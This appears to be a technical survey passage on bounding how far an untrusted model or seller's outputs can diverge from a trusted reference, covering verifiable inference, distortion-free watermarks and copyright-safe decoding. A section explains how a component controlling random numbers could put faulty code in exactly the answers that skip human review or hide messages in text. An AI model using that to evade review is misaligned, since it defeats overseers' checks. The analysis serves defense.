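If a machine sometimes crashes for reasons unrelated to its answers, the answers it does return still follow p. Similarly, abstention in rejection sampling does not change the distribution of the returned answers, because the chance of accepting an answer within n rounds does not depend on which answer is accepted.

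The trainer can limit the damage by capping how much a seller may withhold. If the seller delivers a share s of its draws, no answer can become more than 1/s times as likely as under p, because the seller cannot deliver an answer more often than it draws it. The maximum divergence is then at most log₂(1/s) bits. In the example, s is 0.75, and B and C both reach the limit of 1.33 times their original probability. Requiring sellers to deliver 90% of their draws would limit the increase to 11%. The trainer would have to apply this requirement separately to each kind of prompt, since a seller could otherwise withhold answers mainly on the few prompts it cares about.

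Reliquary makes selective withholding expensive but does not rule it out. A seller can only withhold a whole group of 16 answers, and it loses the pay for all of them. It cannot draw new answers, because the noise is fixed for each prompt and model version, so a second account that took the same job would get the same noise. Fanucci and El Hassani state that their guarantee does not cover withheld groups.

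The server's own checks also select among answers, because they reject those with many mismatches, and mismatches depend on the noise. Over the 131 training steps with full records, the server excluded 1.46% of answers individually and at most another 1.0% as part of rejected groups. Since the pull averages to zero over all answers, the pull from the accepted ones is equal and opposite to the pull from the excluded ones, so it is at most the excluded share times the average size of an excluded answer's update. Fanucci and El Hassani expect these exclusions to tilt training slightly toward q but have not measured the effect.

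### Results from the lab and the network

Fanucci and El Hassani trained a 2-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with different kinds of mismatch. The table shows the average reward over the last 20 steps. Two numbers in a cell come from two runs.

| Mismatch and learning rate | Steps | No correction | Substitution | Correction with the true q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 5 in a million | 120 | 0.001, 0.000 | 0.824, 0.805 | 0.844, 0.824 |
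| Strong, 2 in a million | 120 | 0.791 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Strong, 2 in a million | 272 or more | 0.184 | 0.779 | not tested |
| 8-bit seller, 2 in a million | 120 | 0.816 | 0.765 | not reported |

At the higher learning rate, training without correction collapsed after 41 and 44 steps. At the lower rate it looked better than substitution for 120 steps, then collapsed at step 184, while substitution was still stable after 323. Substitution did almost as well as a correction that had access to the true q.

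Substitution lowered reward by about 0.05 when the seller ran an 8-bit model that was four versions behind. This is the most realistic mismatch in the table, and the uncorrected run did not collapse within its 120 steps. A trainer planning a short run with mildly different machines may therefore do better without substitution.

The run on the real network lasted from October 22 to November 2, 2026. It took 158 optimizer steps and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 seller accounts. The picks matched at 97.9% of uncertain positions, and the trainer substituted 1.21% of all tokens. The server never had to skip a step because of an unstable gradient. In steps 3 to 6, its checks rejected eight groups with match rates as low as 58%, from a seller that was either faulty or cheating.

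The model improved on all eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, its score rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. The largest gains were in task families that also appeared in training. Fanucci and El Hassani did not train the same model without substitution, so it is unclear how much substitution contributed. The lack of a collapse is also weak evidence that substitution helped, because the uncorrected lab run at the same learning rate also lasted longer than 158 steps.

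### Checking that a machine ran the promised model

A trainer could instead try to verify that the seller's q is the promised p. Customers who buy answers from a hosted model want to make the same check, and several methods for it now exist, though they require very different amounts of resources.

**Activation commitments** are compressed records of a model's internal values. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, using 258 bytes each time. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the values, with some tolerance for rounding. In the paper's tests, the check caught every change of model or prompt and every switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Making the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds. The margin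 between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was small.

These records show that the promised model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider can write an answer with a cheaper model, or by hand, and then run the promised model over it to produce valid records. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Activation commitments therefore do not limit how far the output distribution m can be from p.

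**Fixed-seed audits**, such as the method of Karvonen and colleagues, check a provider's choice of tokens by recomputing each one with an agreed random seed. This adds no work for the provider, and the verifier runs the model once over the finished text. The method also resists a trick that defeats tests based on average token probability, in which a provider with a compressed model adjusts the temperature until the average looks right.

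However, the evidence is statistical. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, and a batch that size can pass even if one short answer in it is wrong. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model cannot run the audit themselves.

**Cryptographic proofs** let a client check a reply without having the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the model and then proves that a reply follows from it. Until recently, producing the proof took far too long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 388 seconds on a consumer GPU to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

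Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a spot check. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks each value on it against the values that feed into it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the proof is about 3.4 megabytes. The method is designed to catch a provider that runs a clearly different model. It is less likely to catch a provider that forges values, because a single path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding one altered value in a layer of 4,096. Anchuri and colleagues leave full security for language models as an open problem.

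Complete proofs became much faster in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token after a given text. It does not cover random sampling, and a provider can cut a reply short without invalidating the proof.

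*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produces a proof covering an entire reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the reply, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token reply from a 32-billion-parameter model. The proof for such a reply is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The proof does not hide the weights, so the method suits models whose weights are already public.

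Sable needs a model that works entirely in whole numbers, so that rounding cannot change the result. This gives the client a precisely defined reference, but one that differs slightly from the original model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to avoid this change by proving replies from ordinary serving software with random sampling. One such proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

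| Method | What a passing check shows | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Activation commitment | The promised model processed this text | 0.26 ms and about 8 bytes per token |
| Fixed-seed audit | A large batch of tokens fits the promised model and sampling rule | None beyond using the agreed seed |
| Random-path check | The reply did not come from a clearly different model | 5.8 ms and 3.4 MB |
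| FlashProve | A token is the promised model's most likely choice | 70 to 95 times the computation |
| Sable | Every token, random choice and stopping decision is correct | 41 to 50 times the generation time |

Even a perfect proof makes m equal to p only if the provider cannot choose the random seed. A provider that tries 1,000 seeds has a 63% chance of finding an output that p produces once in a thousand draws, and it can then deliver that output with a valid proof. Solberg prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies. The provider can still withhold a reply it dislikes, and proofs about delivered replies cannot show why another one is missing. The client has to count unanswered requests and must not let the provider retry with a new seed.

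## Watermarks that leave the distribution of text unchanged

A provider that chooses its own random seed can influence which output it delivers, even if it runs the right model and follows the sampling rule at every step. Text watermarking is a harmless use of this freedom. It puts a statistical pattern in generated text that lets someone with a secret key recognise the text later. Some watermarks leave the probability of every answer unchanged, so text can follow the trusted reference p exactly and still carry a signal.

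Companies already use such watermarks. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, which Google applies to the output of its Gemini models. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version that Anthropic adopted to comply with the EU AI Act. In November, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported that Claude marked much of its text but most people could not test for the mark.

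### Sampling with a secret key

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces SynthID to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. His scheme uses the same Gumbel-max rule as drafter-invariant speculative decoding, which outputs the token with the smallest −ln(u_i)/p_i. The only difference is that the numbers u_i come from a secret key instead of a fresh random source. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) made the scheme exact for a whole answer. In their version, the provider and the detector share a secret list with one number for every vocabulary token at every position.

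Each token follows p when averaged over all possible lists, so a reader without the key sees an ordinary sample. But once the list is fixed, the prompt determines the answer.

The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. For each token, it looks up that token's number u and adds −ln(u) to a total. If the text is independent of the key, −ln(u) averages 1. In marked text, the chosen token x had the smallest waiting time −ln(u)/p(x). That smallest time averages 1 whichever token is chosen, so −ln(u) averages only p(x).

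With p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at every position, marked tokens have an average score of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A 35-token text then has a total score of about 13 with the watermark and about 35 without it. If the detector knows which numbers belong to which tokens, the probability that unmarked text scores 13 or less is below one in a million.

Users cut and edit text, so Kuditipudi and colleagues' detector searches for the best alignment between the text and the list. With two small models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, 35 tokens were enough to detect the watermark at a false-positive rate of 1%, even after random edits to 40% to 50% of the tokens. With the instruction-following model Alpaca-7B, the detector found the watermark in only about 25% of answers at that rate, although their median length was around 100 tokens.

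Alpaca's answers are harder to detect because they are more predictable. The gap between marked and unmarked tokens averages 1 − p(x), which was 0.59 for LLaMA and 0.28 for Alpaca. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove a bound in which the text length needed for a given confidence grows with the inverse square of this gap, so Alpaca would need about 4.4 times as much text. If the model is certain of every token, no exact watermark can be detected. Anthropic gives the example of the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only one answer is right.

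Green-Red watermarks change the distribution of text by using a key to divide the vocabulary into green and red lists and raising the probability of green tokens. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such scheme was detected in 99.4% of 200-token texts at a nominal false-positive rate of one in 100,000. But changing the distribution does not always make detection easier. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that their exact watermark was slightly easier to detect than a Green-Red scheme on OPT and LLaMA text. The Green-Red scheme was easier to detect on Alpaca's answers, largely because it made them less predictable.

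SynthID-Text derives its seed from the key and the last four tokens, then chooses the next token by a tournament. It draws candidate tokens from p, pairs them, and keeps the one in each pair with the higher keyed score, repeating until one token remains. Both candidates in a first-round pair are drawn from p, and the scores favour neither on average, so the winner also follows p. The same argument applies to each later round. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high scores.

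### A fair bit and a secret bit

A single bit illustrates the principle. Let p be a fair coin, b a fixed bit, and k a secret bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The system outputs 0 if b and k match and 1 if they differ. Averaged over k, the output follows p whatever b is, but anyone who knows both b and k can predict it with certainty. *SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fair bit in this way to show that the output can depend completely on the key even when its distribution, averaged over keys, is unchanged.

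The table compares the system with an ordinary coin when b = 0.

| Secret bit | Output | Probability with an ordinary coin | Probability with the keyed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The output alone has the same distribution in both cases, but the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of secret and output, is different.

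Mutual information measures this dependence. For an output X and a secret S,

I(X; S) = Σ P(x, s) log₂ [P(x, s)/(P(x)P(s))],

where the sum runs over all combinations. This is the KL divergence from the actual joint distribution to the one that X and S would have if they were independent, and it is zero only if they are independent. It is 0 for the ordinary coin and 1 bit for the keyed rule. For a token drawn from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with keyed random numbers, it is 1.49 bits. That is all the randomness the token has, because the key determines it completely.

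### When the component controls the random numbers

Suppose p writes faulty code in 1% of its answers to some prompt, and the operator lets a random 1% of answers skip human review. If faults and reviews are independent, one answer in 10,000 is both faulty and unreviewed. A component that controls the random numbers, and can predict which answers will skip review, can put the faults in exactly those answers. The share of faulty answers is still 1% and m still equals p, but one answer in 100 is now both faulty and unreviewed. A component could also use the random numbers to hide messages in text that follows p exactly.

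The mutual information between faults and reviews is only 0.08 bits in this example, even though the dangerous combination has become 100 times more likely. Mutual information is an average, so a small value protects against rare events as poorly as a small KL divergence does.

To rule this out, the guarantee must hold conditional on everything the component knows. If s is that knowledge, then m(x | s) = p(x) must hold for every x and s. The output is then independent of s, so unreviewed answers are faulty no more often than reviewed ones.

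This stronger guarantee holds if the trusted side draws the random numbers independently of s and the output depends only on p and those numbers. Some speculative decoding rules provide the second property, which is called drafter invariance. Under these two conditions, the probability of output x for any s is the probability that fresh random numbers select x, which is p(x). If the component sees the numbers after the operator has fixed them, it can predict the output but cannot change it.

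The standard acceptance rule of speculative decoding does not meet the second premise. With p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the outcome depends on the drafted token as follows:

| Drafted token | How often | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | A |
| B | 30% | B |
| C | 50% | A with probability 0.6, C with probability 0.4 |

Overall, the output is A, B or C with the correct probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the mutual information between the drafted token and the output is exactly 1 bit. A remote drafter could report q correctly and draw each token with the right frequency, yet use information it has to choose when to draw each one, and counting tokens would not reveal this. As with false reports of q, the operator can prevent this by drawing the proposals with its own code.

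A provider has less influence if it can only return one of R independent draws from p or return nothing. Its choice can then reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits of what it knows, which is about 10 bits if it tries 1,000 seeds.

### A limit that holds for every key

A watermark cannot satisfy the stronger guarantee with respect to its own key. Kim and colleagues prove that if the text follows p exactly for every key, then the text is independent of the key. The mutual information between the two is therefore zero, and no detector can recover anything.

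A watermark designer can instead limit the change for each key. Kim and colleagues limit the change at each token, measured in total variation distance or KL divergence, and shift as much probability as the limit allows toward a token that the key selects. A rare token can still become much more likely under either kind of limit, and they note that capping the increase can help.

In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) require that, for every key, the probability of each whole answer stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε times its probability under p. This limits the maximum divergence from p to ε nats. They aim to estimate how much text in a large collection comes from a model without exposing individual users.

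Their faster method is a form of rejection sampling. A keyed hash labels every complete answer green or red, usually with equal probability. The system draws an answer from p and returns it if it is green. If it is red, the system returns it with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise draws again. To limit computation, the system returns the 20th draw, if it gets that far, regardless of colour.

A single answer reveals less when ε is smaller. In the table below, the ranges for the estimated share of marked text come from Han and Hashimoto's experiments with mixtures of 2,000 web-style texts. The other figures are calculated by assuming that half the probability under p falls on green answers and leaving out the cap on draws.

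| ε | Largest factor allowed | Draws per answer | Marked answers that are green | 90% range for the estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 73% | ± 7.2 points |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 88% | ± 4.0 points |
| 3 | 20.1 | 1.9 | 95% | ± 3.1 points |

At ε = 1, someone who thinks a text has a 50% chance of coming from the model should raise that estimate to only 59% if the text is green. Half of unmarked texts are also green, so colour is weak evidence about a single text, but the evidence adds up across thousands of texts.

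The method still needs the model's answers to vary. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, that answer has one colour and the watermark cannot change how often it appears. Han and Hashimoto found larger errors with programming problems than with essays. Small edits also destroy the signal, because the hash covers the exact sequence of tokens.

A limit of this kind would also restrict an untrusted component if it held for all the information available to the component. In the code-review example, with a limit of ε = 1, faulty, unreviewed answers could be at most 2.7 times as common as under independence, instead of 100 times.

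### Using the same key again

An exact watermark also stops being exact across a set of answers if the provider reuses its random numbers. Ten flips of the keyed coin with the same secret bit all give the same result. Each flip is fair on its own, but ten ordinary flips would all agree only about once in 500 tries.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, distinguish between watermarks that are exact for one token, for one answer and for many answers. They prove that no watermark can be exact for many answers if keys repeat. With keyed Gumbel sampling and a fixed key, the average total variation distance from p is 1 − Σp(x)², which is 0.62 when p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

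They measured the effect by generating 100 summaries for each of 1,000 prompts and comparing the average perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is, of marked and unmarked summaries. The average gap was 1.89 for Gumbel sampling, compared with 0.30 between two sets of unmarked summaries. Wu and colleagues reduced the gap with a watermark that leaves more of each choice to fresh random numbers. The key divides the probability into two equal halves, and the provider samples from one half with probability β and from the other with probability 1 − β. With β = 0.3, the gap was only 0.31. But in separate tests on text generation, raising β from 0 to 0.3 reduced the share of marked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate from 95% to 41%.

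Keys can also repeat within an answer. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a version in which the random numbers depended only on the previous token, and prompted Alpaca to write lists. The same numbers recurred after every comma or line break, so the lists became repetitive. Making the numbers depend on more of the preceding tokens means they repeat less often, but a single edit then disrupts more of the watermark signal.

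Their own scheme starts each answer at a random place in the shared list, so reuse is rare if the list is much longer than mT² for T answers of m tokens. For 1,000 answers of 500 tokens, that means far more than 500 million positions, and detection time grows in proportion to the list's length. Dathathri and colleagues configured SynthID-Text to be exact for one answer and accepted some loss of variety between answers, because exactness across more answers weakens detection and requires more computation.

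*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) distinguishes exactness for a single query from undetectability. Undetectability means that, without the key, no feasible test can distinguish marked from unmarked text, even after many queries. Aaronson credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with strengthening his scheme in this way. But Han and Hashimoto point out that undetectability does not keep the text close to p for a known key, so it does not restrict a component that holds the key.

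Their own limit holds for every key but covers one answer at a time, and they do not claim to protect a user who makes unlimited queries. At ε = 1, an investigator with about 25 different answers that one person got from the model could detect the watermark roughly half the time, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

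## Copyright protection by staying close to a model that never saw the work

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, and a user who publishes such a passage may infringe copyright without knowing it. Developers could leave protected works out of the training data, but their models would lose much of what they learn from good books and journalism. With a divergence limit, the developer instead trains on everything and keeps the output distribution m close to that of a safe model that was not trained on the work in question.

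Vyas and colleagues formalized this idea as near access-freeness. For each protected work C, let the safe model p_C be a model trained on data without C. A system m is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, the divergence of m from p_C is at most k bits. With maximum divergence, m is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce a copy of C. The safe model can reproduce a long passage of C only by chance. If it gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 1/8, the whole passage has probability 2^−300, and with a limit of 20 bits, m produces the passage with probability at most 2^−280.

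The definition follows US law, under which a copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Under this definition, the trusted reference changes from work to work. Training a separate safe model for every book would take too many training runs, so Vyas and colleagues suggest options that need fewer, such as a model trained only on data older than the work or one trained on a small, carefully vetted collection. Their main proposal needs only two models.

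### Combining two models trained on separate data

The developer splits the training data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one, then trains a model with distribution p₁ on the first half and a model with distribution p₂ on the second. The safe model for each work is the one trained on the other half. Neither model is trustworthy on its own, since each may have memorised the works in its own half.

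The combined system gives each output y the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1:

m(y) = min(p₁(y), p₂(y))/Z.

Here Z is the overlap of the two models, which equals 1 − d, where d is their total variation distance. Since the minimum never exceeds either probability, m(y) is at most p₁(y)/Z and at most p₂(y)/Z. The maximum divergence of m from either model is therefore at most log₂(1/(1 − d)) bits.

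Vyas and colleagues also give a version for KL divergence, in which m(y) is proportional to the geometric mean √(p₁(y)p₂(y)). For every output, the log ratios of m to p₁ and of m to p₂ add up to 2 log₂(1/Z), where Z is now the sum of the geometric means. The two KL divergences therefore have the same sum, and since neither is negative, each is at most that sum.

In the following example, A and B are ordinary texts. The first model has memorised one novel and the second has memorised another, and each assigns a probability of one in a million to the novel it was not trained on.

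| Output | p₁ | p₂ | Minimum rule | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| Novel 1 | 0.2 | 1 in a million | 1.7 in a million | 577 in a million |
| Novel 2 | 1 in a million | 0.2 | 1.7 in a million | 577 in a million |

The proven limits are almost equal, at 0.74 bits of maximum divergence for the minimum rule and 0.73 bits of KL divergence for the geometric mean. But the geometric mean makes each novel 577 times as likely as under its safe model, compared with 1.7 times for the minimum rule. KL limits are therefore weak for rare events even in a construction designed to prevent copying.

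Combining the models need not reduce quality. Vyas and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter models on separate parts of a web text collection and combined them token by token. Prediction loss fell from 3.20 to 3.16 with the minimum rule and to 3.13 with the geometric mean, probably because averaging two models cancels some of their errors. The average divergence per token was 7% of the text's entropy (its average unpredictability) under the minimum rule and 1.7% under the geometric mean. If these averages held everywhere, the probability of copying a passage would shrink quickly with its length, but they are least likely to hold where one model has memorised a passage and the other has not.

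If a work appears in several training items, the developer needs more models. When each work appears in at most n items, splitting the data into n + 1 separate portions and training one model on each guarantees that at least one model never saw the work. The minimum is then over all n + 1 models.

### Rejecting outputs that only the risky model would write

The developer may already have a strong model trained on everything. Its distribution q is the untrusted component. A second construction by Vyas and colleagues filters its outputs:

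1. Draw a complete output y from q.
2. Compute log₂(q(y)/p(y)) for every safe model p.
3. Return y if none of these log ratios exceeds a threshold k. Otherwise draw again.

Let ν be the probability that a draw passes. The final system produces a passing output y with probability q(y)/ν. Since q(y) is at most 2^k p(y), the system's maximum divergence from p is at most k + log₂(1/ν) bits. The sampler needs 1/ν draws on average. A similar threshold on a log ratio can keep a chatbot on topic.

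In the example, suppose a model trained on all the data gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and each novel 0.1. The largest log ratio is 0.4 bits for A and B and 16.6 bits for the novels. With a threshold of 1 bit, the sampler accepts 80% of draws and never returns a novel. Its proven limit is 1.32 bits.

Vyas and colleagues tested the filter on small images. They added copies of two pictures to a standard training set until the copies made up about 2% of it, and the resulting image model often reproduced them. The log ratios fell into two separate groups, one for the copied pictures and one for everything else. A threshold of 500 bits, which lay between the groups, removed 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy.

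Because these images contain a lot of information, a safe model gives a particular image a probability of only around 2^−7680, Vyas and colleagues estimate. Increasing that by a factor of 2^500 still leaves an exact copy practically impossible. The calculation does not cover near copies, which are more likely.

The minimum and geometric-mean rules are hard to apply to long answers as a whole because Z is a sum over every possible string. CP-Fuse, which Abad and colleagues published in 2025, instead combines two models one token at a time. At each position, it adds up, for each model, how far the text so far has diverged from what that model would write and how much the next token would add to that divergence. It then chooses the next-token distribution that minimises the larger of the two totals. If the text starts to follow a passage that only one model has memorised, the rule gives more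 weight to the other model. The operator cannot set how much divergence CP-Fuse allows.

### Anchored Decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) added such a setting in *Anchored Decoding*. The method uses a safe model p, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and a risky model q. The operator sets a budget K that limits the KL divergence from the safe model over a whole answer, and the system stays as close to the risky model as the budget allows.

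At each token, the system solves a small optimisation problem. Among all next-token distributions m with KL(m‖p) at most k_t, it finds the one with the smallest KL(m‖q). If q itself is within the limit, the system uses q. Otherwise it puts a price λ on divergence from p and looks for the minimum of KL(m‖q) + λ KL(m‖p). At the minimum, ln(m(x)/q(x)) + λ ln(m(x)/p(x)) has the same value for every token x, and solving for m gives a weighted geometric mean:

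m(x) = p(x)^(1−w) q(x)^w / Z, with w = 1/(1 + λ).

A weight of 0 gives the safe model and a weight of 1 gives the risky one. The system searches numerically for the largest weight that stays within the limit. If the safe model's distribution is p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the risky model's is q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), a limit of 0.07 nats gives a weight of one half and a combined distribution of m = (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). With a limit of 0.275 nats or more, the system uses q unchanged.

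By the chain rule for KL divergence, a whole answer stays within K if the per-token limits add up to at most K.

He and colleagues could have given every token the same limit k = K/T, where T is the maximum number of tokens. But the two models agree closely on most tokens and differ sharply on a few, so equal limits would waste most of the budget. The system instead carries unspent budget forward. At token t, the limit is

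k_t = max(0, k·t − divergence spent so far − initial deduction).

If k is 1.5 nats and the first ten tokens use 0.2 nats each, the eleventh may use up to 14.5. By induction, the total used after t tokens never exceeds the larger of zero and k·t minus the deduction, so it cannot exceed K by the end.

The initial deduction depends on the prompt. The system computes ln(q/p) for each prompt token and averages the five largest positive values. High values suggest that the risky model has memorised the text in the prompt. With a deduction of 6 nats and k = 1.5, the first four tokens of the answer come from the safe model alone. He and colleagues added this step because they found that copying usually begins early in an answer. The trade-off between copying and quality worsened when they removed the deduction, fixed the limit per token, or made the whole budget available at the start.

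### Measured copying and quality

He and his colleagues tested six pairs of models. The safe models were TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model they trained for the purpose, and the existing Comma 7B. The models in the first pair in the table below share a vocabulary, so the system works with tokens. In the other five pairs, the vocabularies differ, so the system converts both models' predictions into probabilities for the next byte and applies the same rule to those.

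He and colleagues tested copying with passages from 16 copyrighted novels. Each system continued a passage, and they compared the result with the real text on six measures of overlap. The copying gap is the difference between the risky and the safe model on these measures. For each method, they report the best quality among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and another language model scored fluency from 1 to 5.

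| Safe and risky model | Risky model alone | CP-Fuse | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 / 4.04 | 0.20 / 3.21 | 0.53 / 4.02 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 / 4.29 | 0.23 / 3.75 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| TinyComma, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.46 / 4.34 | 0.18 / 3.26 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
| Comma 7B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.46 / 4.34 | 0.25 / 3.95 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
| TinyComma, Llama 4 Scout | 0.56 / 4.53 | 0.27 / 3.97 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
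| Comma 7B, Llama 4 Scout | 0.56 / 4.53 | 0.37 / 4.30 | 0.56 / 4.46 |

Each cell gives factuality and then fluency. Of the safe models alone, TinyComma scored 0.09 and 3.0, and Comma 7B scored 0.16 and 4.1. Anchored Decoding kept nearly all of the risky models' quality. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because CP-Fuse assumes two models of similar ability trained on separate data.

The token-level pair generated text 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone, since a 1.8-billion-parameter model adds little computation to that of a 70-billion-parameter one. Byte-level generation was 1.5 times slower, and computing the deduction delayed the first byte by more than three seconds.

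Closing 75% of an average gap still leaves some copying. With TinyComma and Llama 3.1 at the reported setting, 4.3% of continuations passed a threshold for close overlap with the novel, compared with 23% for the risky model and none for the safe one. With Comma 7B and a budget of 3 nats per byte, which closed about 77% of the gap, the system continued a passage from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* with several lines almost identical to the book.

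### What the budgets guarantee

The experiments used budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token over 200 tokens, so the total budget K ranged from 20 to 4,000. He and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the units are nats, and 20 nats is about 29 bits.

If the safe model gives a 200-token passage probability e^−400, an average of 2 nats per token, the event bound for KL divergence limits the probability of reproducing the passage to about K/400. The table lists this limit alongside the measurements for TinyComma and Llama 3.1.

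| Budget per token | K | Limit from the event bound | Longest copied run, in words | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 0 | e^−400 | 1.7 | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5% | 1.6 | 0.10 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25% | 1.7 | 0.24 | 3.52 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 75% | 1.7 | 0.48 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 1,000 | None | 3.5 | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| 20 | 4,000 | None | 10.6 | 0.54 | 4.05 |
| Risky model | – | None | 10.7 | 0.52 | 4.04 |

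The best reported scores for this pair, 0.53 and 4.02, match a budget of 5 nats per token, or K = 1,000. At that budget the guarantee allows the system to copy the passage every time. The same is true for four other pairs, whose scores match budgets of 1 or 2 nats per byte over 800 bytes, or K = 800 or 1,600. The sixth pair's budget can't be determined from its detailed results, which repeat those for the fifth. At K = 20, where the event bound does limit copying, the system is hardly better than the safe model.

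The total K understates the protection the rule gives, because the rolling budget holds along every possible continuation and not only on average. Suppose the safe model gives each of the 200 tokens the same probability, e^−2 or 13.5%. The chance of copying the whole passage is highest when the system uses the full 1.5 nats on every token, which raises each probability to about 90%. The chance of getting all 200 right is then about one in a billion. The 75% in the table would require a system that copies the passage in three answers out of four and uses none of the budget on the fourth, which the rolling budget forbids. He and colleagues prove the stronger property as a step in their argument but state only the total.

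Shorter excerpts get much less protection. If the system uses no nats on the first 50 tokens, it can use 2 nats on each of the other 150 and copy them with certainty. At 5 nats per token, even the stronger property does not protect the 200-token passage.

The low rate of copying at that budget is therefore a measured result that the theorem does not explain. A likely reason is that a memorised passage contains a few words to which the safe model assigns very low probability. If one of them would exceed the budget, the system writes something else, and the memorised continuation no longer fits. He et al. did find that the two models diverge more, and have more extreme differences, on prompts from protected books than on biographies or new stories from Reddit.

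The distinction matters if the method is used against other dangers, as He and colleagues suggest. Copyright is a favourable case because a long passage is extremely unlikely under the safe model. A malicious line of code or a private address may have a one-in-a-million chance under that model, and forcing it then requires 13.8 nats. At 1.5 nats per token, the system accumulates that much unused budget in ten tokens. At the same budget, TinyComma and Llama 3.1 together solved 48.8% of HumanEval programming problems, compared with 1.8% for TinyComma alone and 50.6% for Llama alone. A budget large enough to bring in nearly all of the risky model's programming ability is unlikely to keep out a flaw that someone planted in its code.

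### Capping every token

He and colleagues also derived a version for maximum divergence. It sets

m(x) = min(c·q(x), e^(k_t) p(x)),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. No token can become more than e^(k_t) times as likely as under the safe model, and the probability that the cap removes from some tokens goes to the others. With the usual p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and a cap of 1.5 times, m is (0.28, 0.42, 0.30).

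Since per-token limits on maximum divergence add up, the log ratio of a whole answer never exceeds K. The probability of the passage in the table is therefore at most e^(K − 400), which is e^−380 for K = 20 and e^−100 for K = 300. At K = 400 this limit also reaches 1 and no longer restricts the probability. Saved budget can still be enough to reproduce a short excerpt.

In tests with TinyComma and Llama 3.1, this version offered a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factuality. He and his colleagues prefer KL divergence because courts judge the overall similarity of two works, so a limit on every single token seems too strict. An operator who mainly wants a provable limit on copying has good reason to choose the cap.

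### Meeting the definition while copying

Cohen proved that the minimum rule of Vyas and colleagues can return a protected work verbatim, even when the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. His example uses a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas. The model returns the stored work when prompted with that description and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model.

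Suppose only the first half of the data contains the work. Given the work's description, p₁ returns the work with probability 1. The second model has no entry for the work, so it writes ordinary text and gives the work a tiny probability, say 2^−500. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2^−500 for the work and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the system returns the work every time.

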